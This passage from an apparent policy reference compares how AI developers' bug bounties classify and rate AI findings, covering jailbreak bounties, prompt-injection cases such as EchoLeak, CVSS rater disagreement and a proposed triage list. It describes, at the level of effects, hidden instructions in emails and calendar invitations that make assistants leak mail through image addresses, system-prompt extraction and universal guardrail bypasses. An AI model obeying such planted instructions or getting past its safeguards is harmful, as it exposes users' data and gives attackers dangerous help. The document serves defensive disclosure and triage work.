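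OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold excludes attacks that a patient attacker could use, such as an email that hijacks an agent 10 per cent of the time. It is also hard to apply to borderline results. If an attack's true success rate is exactly 50 per cent, about 38 per cent of ten-try tests will show fewer than five successes. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many tries to make, so a reporter with a borderline result should run many more than ten and state the number.

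OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty, giving as examples those that produce rude language or information anyone can find with a search engine. It may accept other findings case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A finding can therefore be ineligible for a reward because nobody knows how to fix it. Requiring a known fix is sensible for a programme meant to produce repairs, but it does not measure how much harm a finding can cause.

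The biology bounty is the main exception to OpenAI's rule against accepting jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to all five biosafety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI now pays more than six times as much for a universal biology jailbreak as for the worst agent hijack in its safety bounty.

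### Anthropic's three routes

Anthropic's security bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The rules it published on HackerOne in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report to a separate email address. The rules don't mention prompt injection, so a reporter has to show a flaw in the product around the model. Guan did this with Claude Code, in the case Anthropic rated 9.4.

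Two notes about Claude Code narrow which findings qualify. The first covers the agent's permission check, which normally asks the user before running a command. Anthropic is rebuilding the check and still welcomes reports of ways around it, but expects to close many as duplicates if the rebuild will fix them. The second covers a mode in which the agent edits files without asking. If other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible.

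Anthropic also pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause, so the total payout depends on what staff consider the cause. For the three leaks in Thacker's mail assistant, the reporter earns one bounty if staff trace them all to the model confusing data with instructions, but three if they trace each leak to a separate missing check on the model's output.

For biology, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. Accepted researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the current filters. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric and pays more the more detailed and accurate they are, so a jailbreak that stops the refusals but ruins the answers earns less.

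Anthropic's process for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks is much more open. When Anthropic published its draft severity scale in July 2026, it opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5. Gleave writes that anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement and can also report it to other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Gleave attributes the openness to outside pressure after the US government's action against Fable 5, and notes that Anthropic's biology programme remains closed.

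Anthropic doesn't accept reports of Claude revealing its system prompt. It doesn't regard this as a cybersecurity risk or try to prevent it, and it publishes the prompts itself.

### Meta, xAI and an outside buyer

Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also exclude jailbreaks and other content issues, according to Gleave. Their programmes focus on conventional problems such as stolen company data, faulty logins and access to other people's accounts. xAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address.

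Researchers can sometimes sell a jailbreak to someone other than the model's developer. Mozilla's 0DIN programme pays $500 to $1,000 for a guardrail jailbreak and $100 for extracting a system prompt, though it doesn't buy prompt extractions for every model. Its other exclusions also vary by model. For Amazon's Nova models, it refuses jailbreaks that produce copyrighted text or information about illicit substances, even though its own scoring tests use a Harry Potter chapter and drug synthesis.

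For applications built on models, 0DIN sets rewards by what the attack does. Making an application change or delete data without authorization earns $2,500 to $7,500, and making it run commands or act on outside systems earns $5,000 to $15,000. Even the lowest of these rewards is more than twice the highest reward for a guardrail jailbreak. These rewards are consistent with the distinction between bypasses and structural flaws, but they also reflect what Mozilla wants to buy, so they can't establish that every jailbreak is less severe.

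### The rules side by side

In this table, "sent elsewhere" means that the company refuses the report in its bounty but offers another channel for it.

| Finding | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text makes an agent leak data or act | Accepted | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Not named, but accepted in Guan's case | Probably accepted if it exposes data or accounts |
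| A user reaches another user's data | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| A universal bypass gives help with biological weapons | Sent elsewhere | Accepted, by application | Accepted, by application | Meta: refused; xAI: sent elsewhere |
| A bypass gives help with cyberattacks | Sent elsewhere | Sent elsewhere | Accepted for Fable 5, unpaid | Meta: refused; xAI: sent elsewhere |
| The model is rude or makes something up | Sent elsewhere | Sent elsewhere | Sent elsewhere | Meta: refused; xAI: sent elsewhere |

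The companies agree most about the second row, where a conventional access check has failed, and least about cyberattack bypasses. Similarly, Microsoft's severity table has ratings for stolen data and privileged actions but none for content issues.

The bounty platform Bugcrowd has its own classification, the Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy. It includes entries for AI applications, such as prompt injection, with suggested priorities from P1 (most urgent) to P5 (informational). OpenAI used the taxonomy for most initial ratings but could change a priority based on likelihood or impact, and it paid nothing for P5 findings. A reporter whose attack is listed in the taxonomy still has to check the company's exclusions.

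### CVE and CWE for AI findings

A finding can earn a bounty without receiving a CVE, or receive a CVE without earning a bounty. The CVE Program authorises organisations, often the vendors themselves, to issue CVE identifiers, and tells them not to refuse one merely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. The finding still has to affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. EchoLeak did, and it received a CVE even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. The cyberattack bypass affects none of the three, which is also why it scores 0.0 under CVSS.

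Vendors have considerable discretion over which findings get a CVE, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a finding is harmless. None of the Comment and Control flaws received a CVE, although they exposed working credentials.

Two entries in the CWE catalogue fit injection flaws especially well. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that text from the developer's instructions. CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, covers products that don't adequately check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policies.

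EchoLeak fits the first entry because Copilot read the email, and the second because Copilot displayed the image address. The second is usually more useful to the team fixing the flaw, because it identifies something developers can reliably restrict.

CWE-1426 also mentions content policies, so a chatbot with a poor output filter can match the entry without having a flaw that qualifies for a CVE. Some AI findings don't need a new entry. The order leak, for example, is a case of CWE-862, *Missing Authorization*.

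### Three refused reports

Vendors and finders often agree on what an attack did but disagree on whether it crossed a security boundary. GitHub at first saw no significant security risk in Guan's report on its coding agent, while Anthropic rated a closely related attack as Critical. For the attack to work, a project member had to assign the hostile bug report to GitHub's agent, but Guan has the better argument because nobody at the project had knowingly agreed to publish the project's keys.

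Consent was also the issue in Tenable's report on instructions hidden in a file name, a problem the vendor left for its Workspace Trust feature to handle. Anthropic reasons similarly when it holds users responsible for Claude Code's automatic edits. Its case is somewhat stronger, because a user who turns on automatic edits has specifically agreed to let the agent change files without asking, while trusting a folder is a much vaguer permission.

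Microsoft's refusal of Russell's four reports on Copilot was easier to justify, even though a rival assistant had blocked the same inputs. Anthropic's rules would have excluded one of the findings, a leaked system prompt, and OpenAI's 2024 rules would have excluded another, commands run inside a sandbox.

### Where refused reports go

Google asks people to report content issues through the feedback buttons in its products. According to SecurityWeek, reports should include the model, the context and other metadata. These details can help staff reproduce a finding because, as Brown and Jaycox explain, closely related models can respond differently to the same query, and a problem can disappear and return as Google adjusts a model.

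The buttons are much less suitable for reporting a technique. When Gleave and a co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, tried them, they could mark a response as "Offensive/Unsafe" or report a harmful action, but they had nowhere to explain the jailbreak that produced it. They received no acknowledgement and couldn't track their report. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but it states that submitting the form doesn't guarantee any action. Someone with a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could therefore flag individual answers without giving Google the information it needs to prevent more of them.

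OpenAI and Anthropic provide somewhat better channels for describing a method. OpenAI set up a feedback form for model behaviour and promised legal protection to people who research such problems within its policy. Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate a finding. A report to a vendor can still go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. Gleave reports that the only response was automated. xAI may have acted on the report without replying, but a finder has no way to know.

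Gleave suspects that companies sometimes stay silent for legal reasons, because acknowledging a report creates a written record that the company knew about a danger, which could help someone sue it for negligence later. This is plausible, but neither Google's missing acknowledgements nor xAI's automated reply shows that it happened, since an understaffed safety team would produce the same silence.

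Finders who know someone at the company can sometimes get around the official channels. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, has needed personal contacts to draw attention to its findings, and most independent researchers lack such contacts. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. CERT/CC has long coordinated fixes across several vendors, which would suit a jailbreak that works on models from different companies, but the developers still have to agree to take part.

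## Do assessors agree, and who should do the grading?

A severity rating can determine how much the finder of a flaw is paid and how soon a company fixes it. Yet two people who score the same flaw with CVSS often reach different ratings, even for familiar kinds of flaws.

### People scoring the same flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each under version 3.1. They focused on three metrics that experienced assessors had described as hard to rate. Two of the flaws were cases of *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in a visitor's browser. A *stored* script is saved on the site and runs for anyone who visits the page, while a *reflected* one runs only if the victim clicks a crafted link.

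| Flaw | Metric | Rating under FIRST's guidance | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 76% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 58% |
| Malicious download in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network | About 70% |
| Malformed PDF in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | About 60% |
| Interception of network traffic | Attack Vector | Network | About 60% |
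| Both cross-site scripting flaws | Scope | Changed | About 40% |
| SQL injection, Chrome and Acrobat | Scope | Unchanged | About 60% |

The Scope results are the worst. About 60 per cent of participants chose Unchanged for every flaw, whether or not that was correct, so their choices revealed almost nothing about the flaw. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

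CVSS v4.0 dropped the Scope metric, and its Passive value for User Interaction suits a victim who only visits a page. But assessors still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins. Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) disagreed about that boundary for EchoLeak.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored, and 68 per cent changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants hadn't become noticeably stricter or more lenient.

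That figure probably overstates the inconsistency in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues picked two of the four retested flaws because people had scored them less consistently than similar ones. The other two were cases of a missing precaution, such as a web server that announces its version number, and some participants doubted that CVSS should cover them at all. But the study didn't test agreement on the metrics that depend most on context. Participants left 67 comments about missing context for the impact ratings, compared with 20 for the three metrics in the table. The impact of an AI finding depends heavily on which tools and data the model can reach, so assessors may well disagree more about it.

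Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well people scored. They did better if they consulted FIRST's documents while scoring, but about 30 per cent had never read them. More than half wrongly counted lost data under availability, which in CVSS covers only the service.

Wunder and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies that compared raters' scores with NVD's. In Holm and Afridi's survey of 384 people, 38 per cent of evaluations had a different severity level from NVD's. Allodi and colleagues found that computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, though the scores from those two groups also varied widely. Allodi and colleagues left out Scope because even the experts who maintain CVSS were still debating it.

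### Language models as raters

Bounty platforms receive reports faster than vendors can assess them, which makes language models attractive as first assessors. *Narratives Mislead*, published in October 2026, gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. The vendor and the finder had already agreed on a CVSS vector for each report.

The best combination of model and prompt got the severity level right for just under 50 per cent of reports. Answering "Medium" every time would have been right for 39 per cent. The most accurate combination was off by 1.58 points on average. Extra training raised the best result to 56 per cent, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is optimistic.

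When the models erred, they usually rated severity too high. Every combination overrated at least 45 per cent of the reports, and the worst overrated 91 per cent. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. The researchers explain that an assessor can justify a high score with one plausible route to serious harm, but must rule out every worse route to justify a low one, and reports rarely contain enough evidence to do that.

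Finders' descriptions made this worse. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could use it to plant login keys. The agreed confidentiality rating was None because the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated it High. Models also treated serious damage as proof that an attack had crossed into another system. When a report left something out, their ratings tended to reflect the worst case.

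Most of these models are now old, and newer ones avoid some of the mistakes. The researchers tried Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports, and it did all the arithmetic correctly. But when one report described only a website that let users change their email address without entering a password, the model reasoned that an attacker could go on to take over the account and scored the flaw 6.1. It lowered the score to 4.2 after the researchers reorganised the report to separate what the finder had demonstrated from what the finder claimed.

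It isn't clear which score was right. Huntr's published score for that flaw is 8.1 and NVD's is 3.5, and the two sources disagreed on three of the four reports. No benchmark records how far independent assessors disagree about the same report, so nobody can tell how much of the models' 50 per cent error rate reflects disagreement among people. The upward bias is still a reason for caution about SkillVetBench and the study of 56 attacks, both of which relied on models' ratings.

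### Agreement under AIVSS and CJS

All these studies used CVSS, so they don't show whether assessors would agree under AIVSS or Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). OWASP's own ratings of the malicious library example changed sharply between AIVSS versions 0.5 and 0.8, which is a poor sign for agreement even allowing for the revised list of factors.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in late June that the severity of the Fable 5 guardrail bypass was still contested, and quoted Anthropic as calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later rated it minor, one step below narrow in its own terms, though it may have used "narrow" informally at first. The dispute shows that parties can disagree about a bypass's severity, but it doesn't measure rater agreement, because the government and Anthropic weren't applying a shared scale to the same evidence. Anthropic published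 CJS partly to give developers and governments consistent terms for such discussions.

### Do scores predict attacks?

Even when assessors agree on a score, it may not help a team decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research published by the ACM, a computing society, which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. By FIRST's estimate of how many CVEs have known exploits, a team that fixed 100 flaws at random would expect only three to five of them to have one.

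The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a particular CVE within the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw and attack records supplied by several security companies. Resilient Cyber reports that a team using EPSS version 3 can cover the same risk as one using a CVSS-based strategy by fixing an eighth as many flaws.

The comparison is a criticism of how people use CVSS more than of CVSS itself, because FIRST designed it to measure severity, not risk. EPSS also leaves out how much harm an attack would do to a particular organisation. For example, a flaw that attackers probe constantly can have a high EPSS score even when it is on a test server that holds nothing of value.

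EPSS is little help with most of the findings discussed here. It scores only CVEs, which excludes pure guardrail bypasses and the Comment and Control flaws. Exploitation may be hard to predict even for injections that receive a CVE, because instructions written like an ordinary business email may not show up as attacks in the records EPSS learns from.

### Federal deadlines without a CVSS score

On 10 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer low-risk ones. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, describes it as a move away from CVSS scores. This change is only partly new. Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching* explains that the directive replaced one from 2019, which required agencies to fix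 Critical and High flaws on internet-facing systems, and one from 2021, which already set deadlines according to known attacks.

Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reproduces the directive's text. It bases each deadline on four questions:

- Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue?
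- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, and each agency works out which of its systems are exposed. The deadlines draw on SSVC's decision trees. Severity is still a factor, because CISA compares the question about control to the CVSS base score. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations of answers, which are condensed here.

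| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and a check | 3 days | 3 days and a check |

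The check is a forensic examination to find out whether attackers have already got in. LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw is in the KEV catalogue. Under the directive, an exploit counts as total control if it reliably reveals login credentials. If the flaw meets that definition, an agency with an exposed LiteLLM gateway has three days to fix it and must do the check, whether or not attackers can automate the attack.

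The directive also handles chance better than CVSS does. An exploit with a low chance of giving total control counts as partial only if the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. An injection that gives the attacker total control 3 per cent of the time would therefore still count as total if nothing limits retries.

Assessors can still disagree when there are fewer questions, and each answer matters more. For EchoLeak, CISA changed its answer on technical impact from partial to total. The same change would cut the deadline from 14 days to three for a flaw that is exposed, automatable and not in the KEV catalogue.

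Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* raises another problem: the table treats each flaw separately, while attackers combine them. Two flaws that an agency may defer individually can together give an attacker a route from a public web server to the centre of the agency's network. The directive also identifies flaws by their CVEs, so it sets no deadline for a finding without a CVE.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its corresponding rules. CISA plans to review the deadlines against data every year.

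### What developers and finders stand to gain

Random disagreement matters more because the people doing the rating have a stake in the result. Finders usually earn more for a severe flaw, which gives them a reason to describe everything it could conceivably lead to, and descriptions of that kind misled the language models.

Developers have the opposite incentive when they grade bypasses of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so a confirmed universal jailbreak damages their reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic both use rubrics that the finder can't see to grade submissions on biological and chemical weapons. The same bypass could get a top rating at one company and little interest from another.

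Non-disclosure agreements make these ratings hard to challenge. Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." A finder who thinks a rating is too low can't show the evidence to an independent expert. It is also unclear whether the finder may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

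Some secrecy is necessary, because anyone who obtains a working bypass before the developer blocks it can use it. That justifies delaying disclosure, but not permanent silence about a bypass that no longer works. The agreements may also put off skilled testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one who was interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty but thought signing was "a lot to ask".

These incentives don't prove that developers' ratings are too low. Gleave complains that developers contest severity, but they may do so because they grade unfairly or because finders overstate their results. Outsiders can't tell which, because both the rubrics and the evidence are hidden.

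### Proposals for outside grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to check whether a submission qualifies as severe. If a developer does its own grading, a finder should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so. Agreements could still keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but would allow reports to governments and other affected developers, and would let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

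In the longer term, the two propose a third-party clearing house. It would take reports all year, grade them against one rubric with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer at the same time. It would pay finders from a fund that the developers supply, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) presents a paper by 34 authors that called for shared reporting infrastructure and protection for outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearing house for known flaws. Appel argued for the center on the grounds that a flaw in one AI system often exists in others with similar training data or designs.

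FLARE-AI, a reporting tool released in July 2026, provides part of this. Its developers audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that people often didn't know what to report or where (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). They also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. A finder answers one set of questions, and the tool is designed to send the report to everyone who needs it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when the tool launched.

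One option is to report flaws through VINCE, the reporting system of the coordination centre CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies when warranted, and can issue CVEs. This could work well for an injection flaw shared by several products. However, a pure guardrail bypass still wouldn't qualify for a CVE, and sending a report to five companies doesn't give them a common way to grade it.

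### The case for leaving grading to developers

The best argument for having developers do the grading is that they know their own products. *CVSS is dead to us*, a post on daniel.haxx.se by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, gives an example from curl, a data transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. Curl's security team had rated a flaw Low because it required unusual circumstances. In late 2024, CISA, an outside assessor, gave the same flaw a CVSS score of 9.1 (Critical). Stenberg proposed 5.3, and within ninety minutes CISA lowered the score to 3.4 without explanation.

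AI developers have an even greater advantage over outsiders. To measure capability gain, an assessor may need a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which the developer is unlikely to hand over. A clearing house would also let more people see each working bypass. Publishing a rubric can be risky too, because an attacker could use a detailed checklist for grading weapons instructions to learn what a complete answer should contain.

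However, curl's source code and fixes are public, so anyone could check the team's reasons for choosing Low. Nobody outside the company can do that for a bypass covered by a non-disclosure agreement. At the time of the dispute, the curl team had a conflict of interest, because its bounty payments depended on the severity levels it assigned, but the public evidence limited how far it could underrate a flaw without being noticed. The example therefore supports developer grading only if outsiders can inspect the evidence. For dangerous bypasses, those outsiders might be a few vetted specialists.

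A shared scale wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if the developers controlled it. Resilient Cyber argues that such a scale would lack credibility and suggests that an organisation like OWASP should run it. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS, an OWASP project. The Frontier Model Forum's scale has the problem Resilient Cyber describes, because the Forum's members build the models. A clearing house would also be only partly independent if it depended on developers for money and access to models.

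Appeals would help, but their results would be easy to misread. In the retest by Wunder and colleagues, 43 per cent of ratings changed even though nobody had money or a reputation at stake. Finders will mostly appeal against ratings that seem too low, and some of those will be low by chance. An independent expert would then raise more ratings than they lowered, even if the developer had graded fairly. To detect bias in the developer's grading, the expert would also have to regrade a random sample of findings that nobody had appealed.

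## What should a list of qualifying and non-qualifying findings contain?

A clear list of what does and doesn't qualify can settle many disputes between finders and developers before testing starts, though they will never agree on every rating. For its bounty programme, Adobe publishes guidance on the AI attacks it most wants reported and a list of AI-specific exclusions.

The list below borrows from several companies' published rules, but its overall design is this reference's own synthesis, including the combination of three outcomes, the entry format, the model table, and the rules for duplicates, chains and re-rating. No company appears to have tried the whole design.

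### Three outcomes instead of two

Most programmes either accept a report or refuse it. Adding a third outcome lets a company take dangerous guardrail bypasses seriously without treating every rude reply from a model as a security flaw.

| Outcome | What somebody gains | Scale | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaw | Data, actions or influence they have no right to | CVSS v4.0 | Product security |
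| Misuse-safeguard failure | Dangerous help that the guardrails should have refused | Capability gain (CJS for cyberattacks) | Safeguards |
| Content issue | Neither of these, only unwanted output | None | Feedback |

Some existing programs already draw parts of this division. 0DIN's *Program Scope* classes an attack as an application issue if it can read, write or execute something through the product, and as a model issue if it affects only the output. OpenAI ran a separate contest for serious bypasses as early as July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

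Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of content issues, but it uses something like capability gain to decide which ones to investigate. Its weapons category covers only information that isn't readily available to the public. Its category for malicious uses covers output that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to do harm.

*Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) reports that the bounty platform Intigriti rates security findings with CVSS and safety findings with a table designed with each customer. Each table reflects that customer's own worst case, so hateful language would rate higher in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. This is a sensible way to rank embarrassing output, but a furniture shop's worst case may not include an attack on a stranger's network made with the model's help. The middle outcome therefore needs a scale based on what the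 attacker gains.

If a list allows only two outcomes, qualifying and non-qualifying, the company usually ends up with a line such as "jailbreaks are out of scope". Someone who finds a way to get a model to help with chemical weapons may read that line and report nothing, or may publish the technique. Many jailbreaks already end up on social media, according to *FLARE-AI*. The line also excludes injection flaws that their finders mislabel as jailbreaks. For example, "I jailbroke your travel agent into booking a free trip" describes a security flaw, but a triager could close the report based on the title alone.

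A company may need to respond quickly even to a bypass that turns out to be minor. CNAS reports that US officials heard about the Fable 5 bypass within days. A company with nobody assigned to measure bypasses would then have little evidence to offer.

Accepting every report also fails, because it overloads the people who triage them. Suppose a programme receives 600 reports a month, and 570 of them describe rude, off-topic or false replies from the model. Reviewing those 570 at 20 minutes each takes 190 hours, more than one full-time triager works in a month, and the other 30 wait in the same queue. If the programme also pays for every report, people can earn money by rewording a prompt that already works, which a language model can do for them.

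### What each entry needs

An entry should describe the effect, such as "an outsider's text makes the assistant send out a user's mail", because the name of a technique is a poor guide to severity. For example, in Docs.rs' *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0*, a copy for programmers of the taxonomy used by the bounty platform Bugcrowd, the prompt injection category has a single entry, system prompt leakage, with a suggested priority of P2 (the second most urgent of five). Microsoft doesn't consider system prompt leakage a vulnerability. Injected Markdown or HTML, the formatting that can make an assistant display an image, is rated P4 in the same taxonomy, although EchoLeak's data got out through a displayed image. Companies can change these priorities for a particular report, but to do so they have to consider more than the label.

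*The trust boundary* field should list both sides, as in "from the sender of an email to the owner of the mailbox". If the list's author can't fill in this field, the entry isn't a security flaw. The field should also include how much help from the victim disqualifies a finding. For example, 0DIN doesn't pay for attacks in which the victim has to paste the attacker's prompt into their own agent.

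*The evidence* has to show that the finder crossed a real boundary. Attacking one's own account doesn't cross one, so most security entries need two test accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. HackerOne, another bounty platform, advises companies to create test accounts in advance and fill them with dummy data. It also recommends postponing non-critical updates to the AI system while a bounty is running, so that researchers can test a stable version.

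Every report also needs the number of trials, the number of successes, the model version, how the finder accessed the model, and the settings, including which tools and memory were on. *FLARE-AI* reports that developers said they need the version and the access channel because one model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Finders often can't see the version, but the company can look it up if the report gives the exact time and a link to the session.

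Longer forms make triage faster but discourage people from reporting. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 reporting systems, among which OpenAI's security form has seven fields and MITRE's form for attacks on AI has 53. FLARE-AI's own form has up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory. A company could similarly open a case with a short description and collect the rest before rating it. It is also worth asking at the start whether the technique is already public. Organisations that receive reports called this critical for setting priorities, but only two of the forms include it.

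Child sexual abuse material needs a separate instruction at the top of the list, because possessing or submitting the evidence can be illegal. FLARE-AI's form checks for it at the start and, if a report involves it, stops the ordinary submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Microsoft's security team can't accept such reports and sends people to other channels.

*The scale* depends on the outcome. A CVSS score of 8.7 and a level of CJS-3 measure different things, so a company should not convert them into one number. It can instead set a response time for each band of each scale. CJS covers only cyberattacks, so until somebody publishes an equivalent for biological and chemical weapons, the safeguards team has to describe the same four factors (gain, breadth, ease and discoverability) in words.

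The company, not the finder, should work out which *team* handles a report. OpenAI moves reports between its safety and security bounties. Google announced in October 2025 that a single panel would review all rewards and pay the highest amount available under its abuse and security tables, according to SecurityWeek. A finder who chooses the wrong category is therefore not paid less.

Staff still need a quick way to sort new reports. FLARE-AI's form includes questions about whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. These are good questions for judging urgency, but the order leak and the cyberattack bypass could get the same answers. Adding "Did anyone's text gain rights that its author lacks?" would separate them.

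Last, the list should state *the conditions for changing the outcome*. For example, a model's promise of a refund is a content issue until a tool pays the refund. With these conditions written down, finders know what they would have to demonstrate, and developers know which future changes should reopen an old report.

### A model list

Each entry in this table also requires the trial counts, version, access channel and settings described above. The outcome determines which severity scale applies and which team handles the finding.

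| What happens | Boundary crossed | Additional evidence | Outcome | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text makes an assistant send out a user's private data | Outsider to user | Two accounts; proof that the data arrived | Security flaw | The data was already public: content issue |
| An outsider's text makes an assistant act through a user's account | Outsider to user | Tool log showing the account used | Security flaw | The user knowingly approved that exact action: no flaw |
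| An outsider's text changes what an assistant tells a user | Outsider to user | Answers with and without the text | Security flaw | Decisions or many users depend on the answer: higher rating |
| A user reads or changes another user's data | User to user | Two accounts | Security flaw | The model invented the data: content issue |
| Text that one person saves steers another person's sessions | Writer to later user | A later session in the second account | Security flaw | Only the writer's sessions read it: rate what it unlocks |
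| A tool gives a user money or a price that company rules forbid | User to company | A completed test order | Security flaw | The assistant only promised it: content issue |
| An agent's commands reach outside its sandbox | User to host system | Output of one harmless command | Security flaw | The commands stay inside: intended feature |
| A system prompt reveals a working credential | User to credential's owner | Where it appeared, without logging in | Security flaw | The prompt holds only instructions: content issue |
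| A user blocks the service for others or gets past a spending cap | User to others or company | Permission first; a small test | Security flaw | Off-topic use within the cap: content issue |
| A technique unlocks expert help with cyberattacks, or makes an agent carry them out | None | Range of tasks; comparison with existing tools | Misuse-safeguard failure | No gain over those tools: content issue |
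| A technique unlocks detailed help with biological or chemical weapons | None | Redacted summary; answers only by a secure route | Misuse-safeguard failure | Answers are useless or easy to find: content issue |
| The assistant swears, leaves its subject or states something false | None | The conversation | Content issue | An outsider's text caused it, or a tool acted on it: security flaw |

The entry on credentials follows a rule Google published in 2023, which accepted system prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. The entry on changed answers departs from Microsoft's table, which leaves manipulated output without a security rating. An outsider who can alter what an assistant tells somebody else has gained influence they shouldn't have. The result is often trivial, but HackerOne gives customers an example of a Critical finding in which an attacker overwrites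 the documents an assistant retrieves, so that every user sees malicious or misleading content.

### Eight reports, triaged

The following reports are invented, and the outcomes apply the model list.

If a pupil gets a homework assistant to swear, the finding is a content issue, because the pupil wrote the message, read the reply and gained nothing else. The triager thanks the pupil, forwards the conversation and takes no further action. The finding would be a security flaw if a classmate could cause the swearing by hiding text in a shared worksheet.

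A visitor persuades a shop's assistant to print its system prompt, which contains a live password for the customer database. The shop should change the password before anyone discusses severity. The exposed password makes this a security flaw. If the password lets anyone on the internet read the whole customer list, the CVSS ratings match those for the worst version of the order leak, and the score is 8.7 (High). The visitor shouldn't log in to prove that the password works, since the shop can easily check that itself.

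A stranger sends an employee a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the employee asks the AI assistant what is on tomorrow's calendar, it copies private emails into an image address, and the employee's browser sends them to the stranger. The finder did this with two test accounts and succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This is a security flaw with a High impact on confidentiality, and the employee's ordinary question counts as Passive interaction. The score is 7.1 (High). Product security should stop the assistant from loading images from unknown websites instead of blocking the wording of the hidden instructions.

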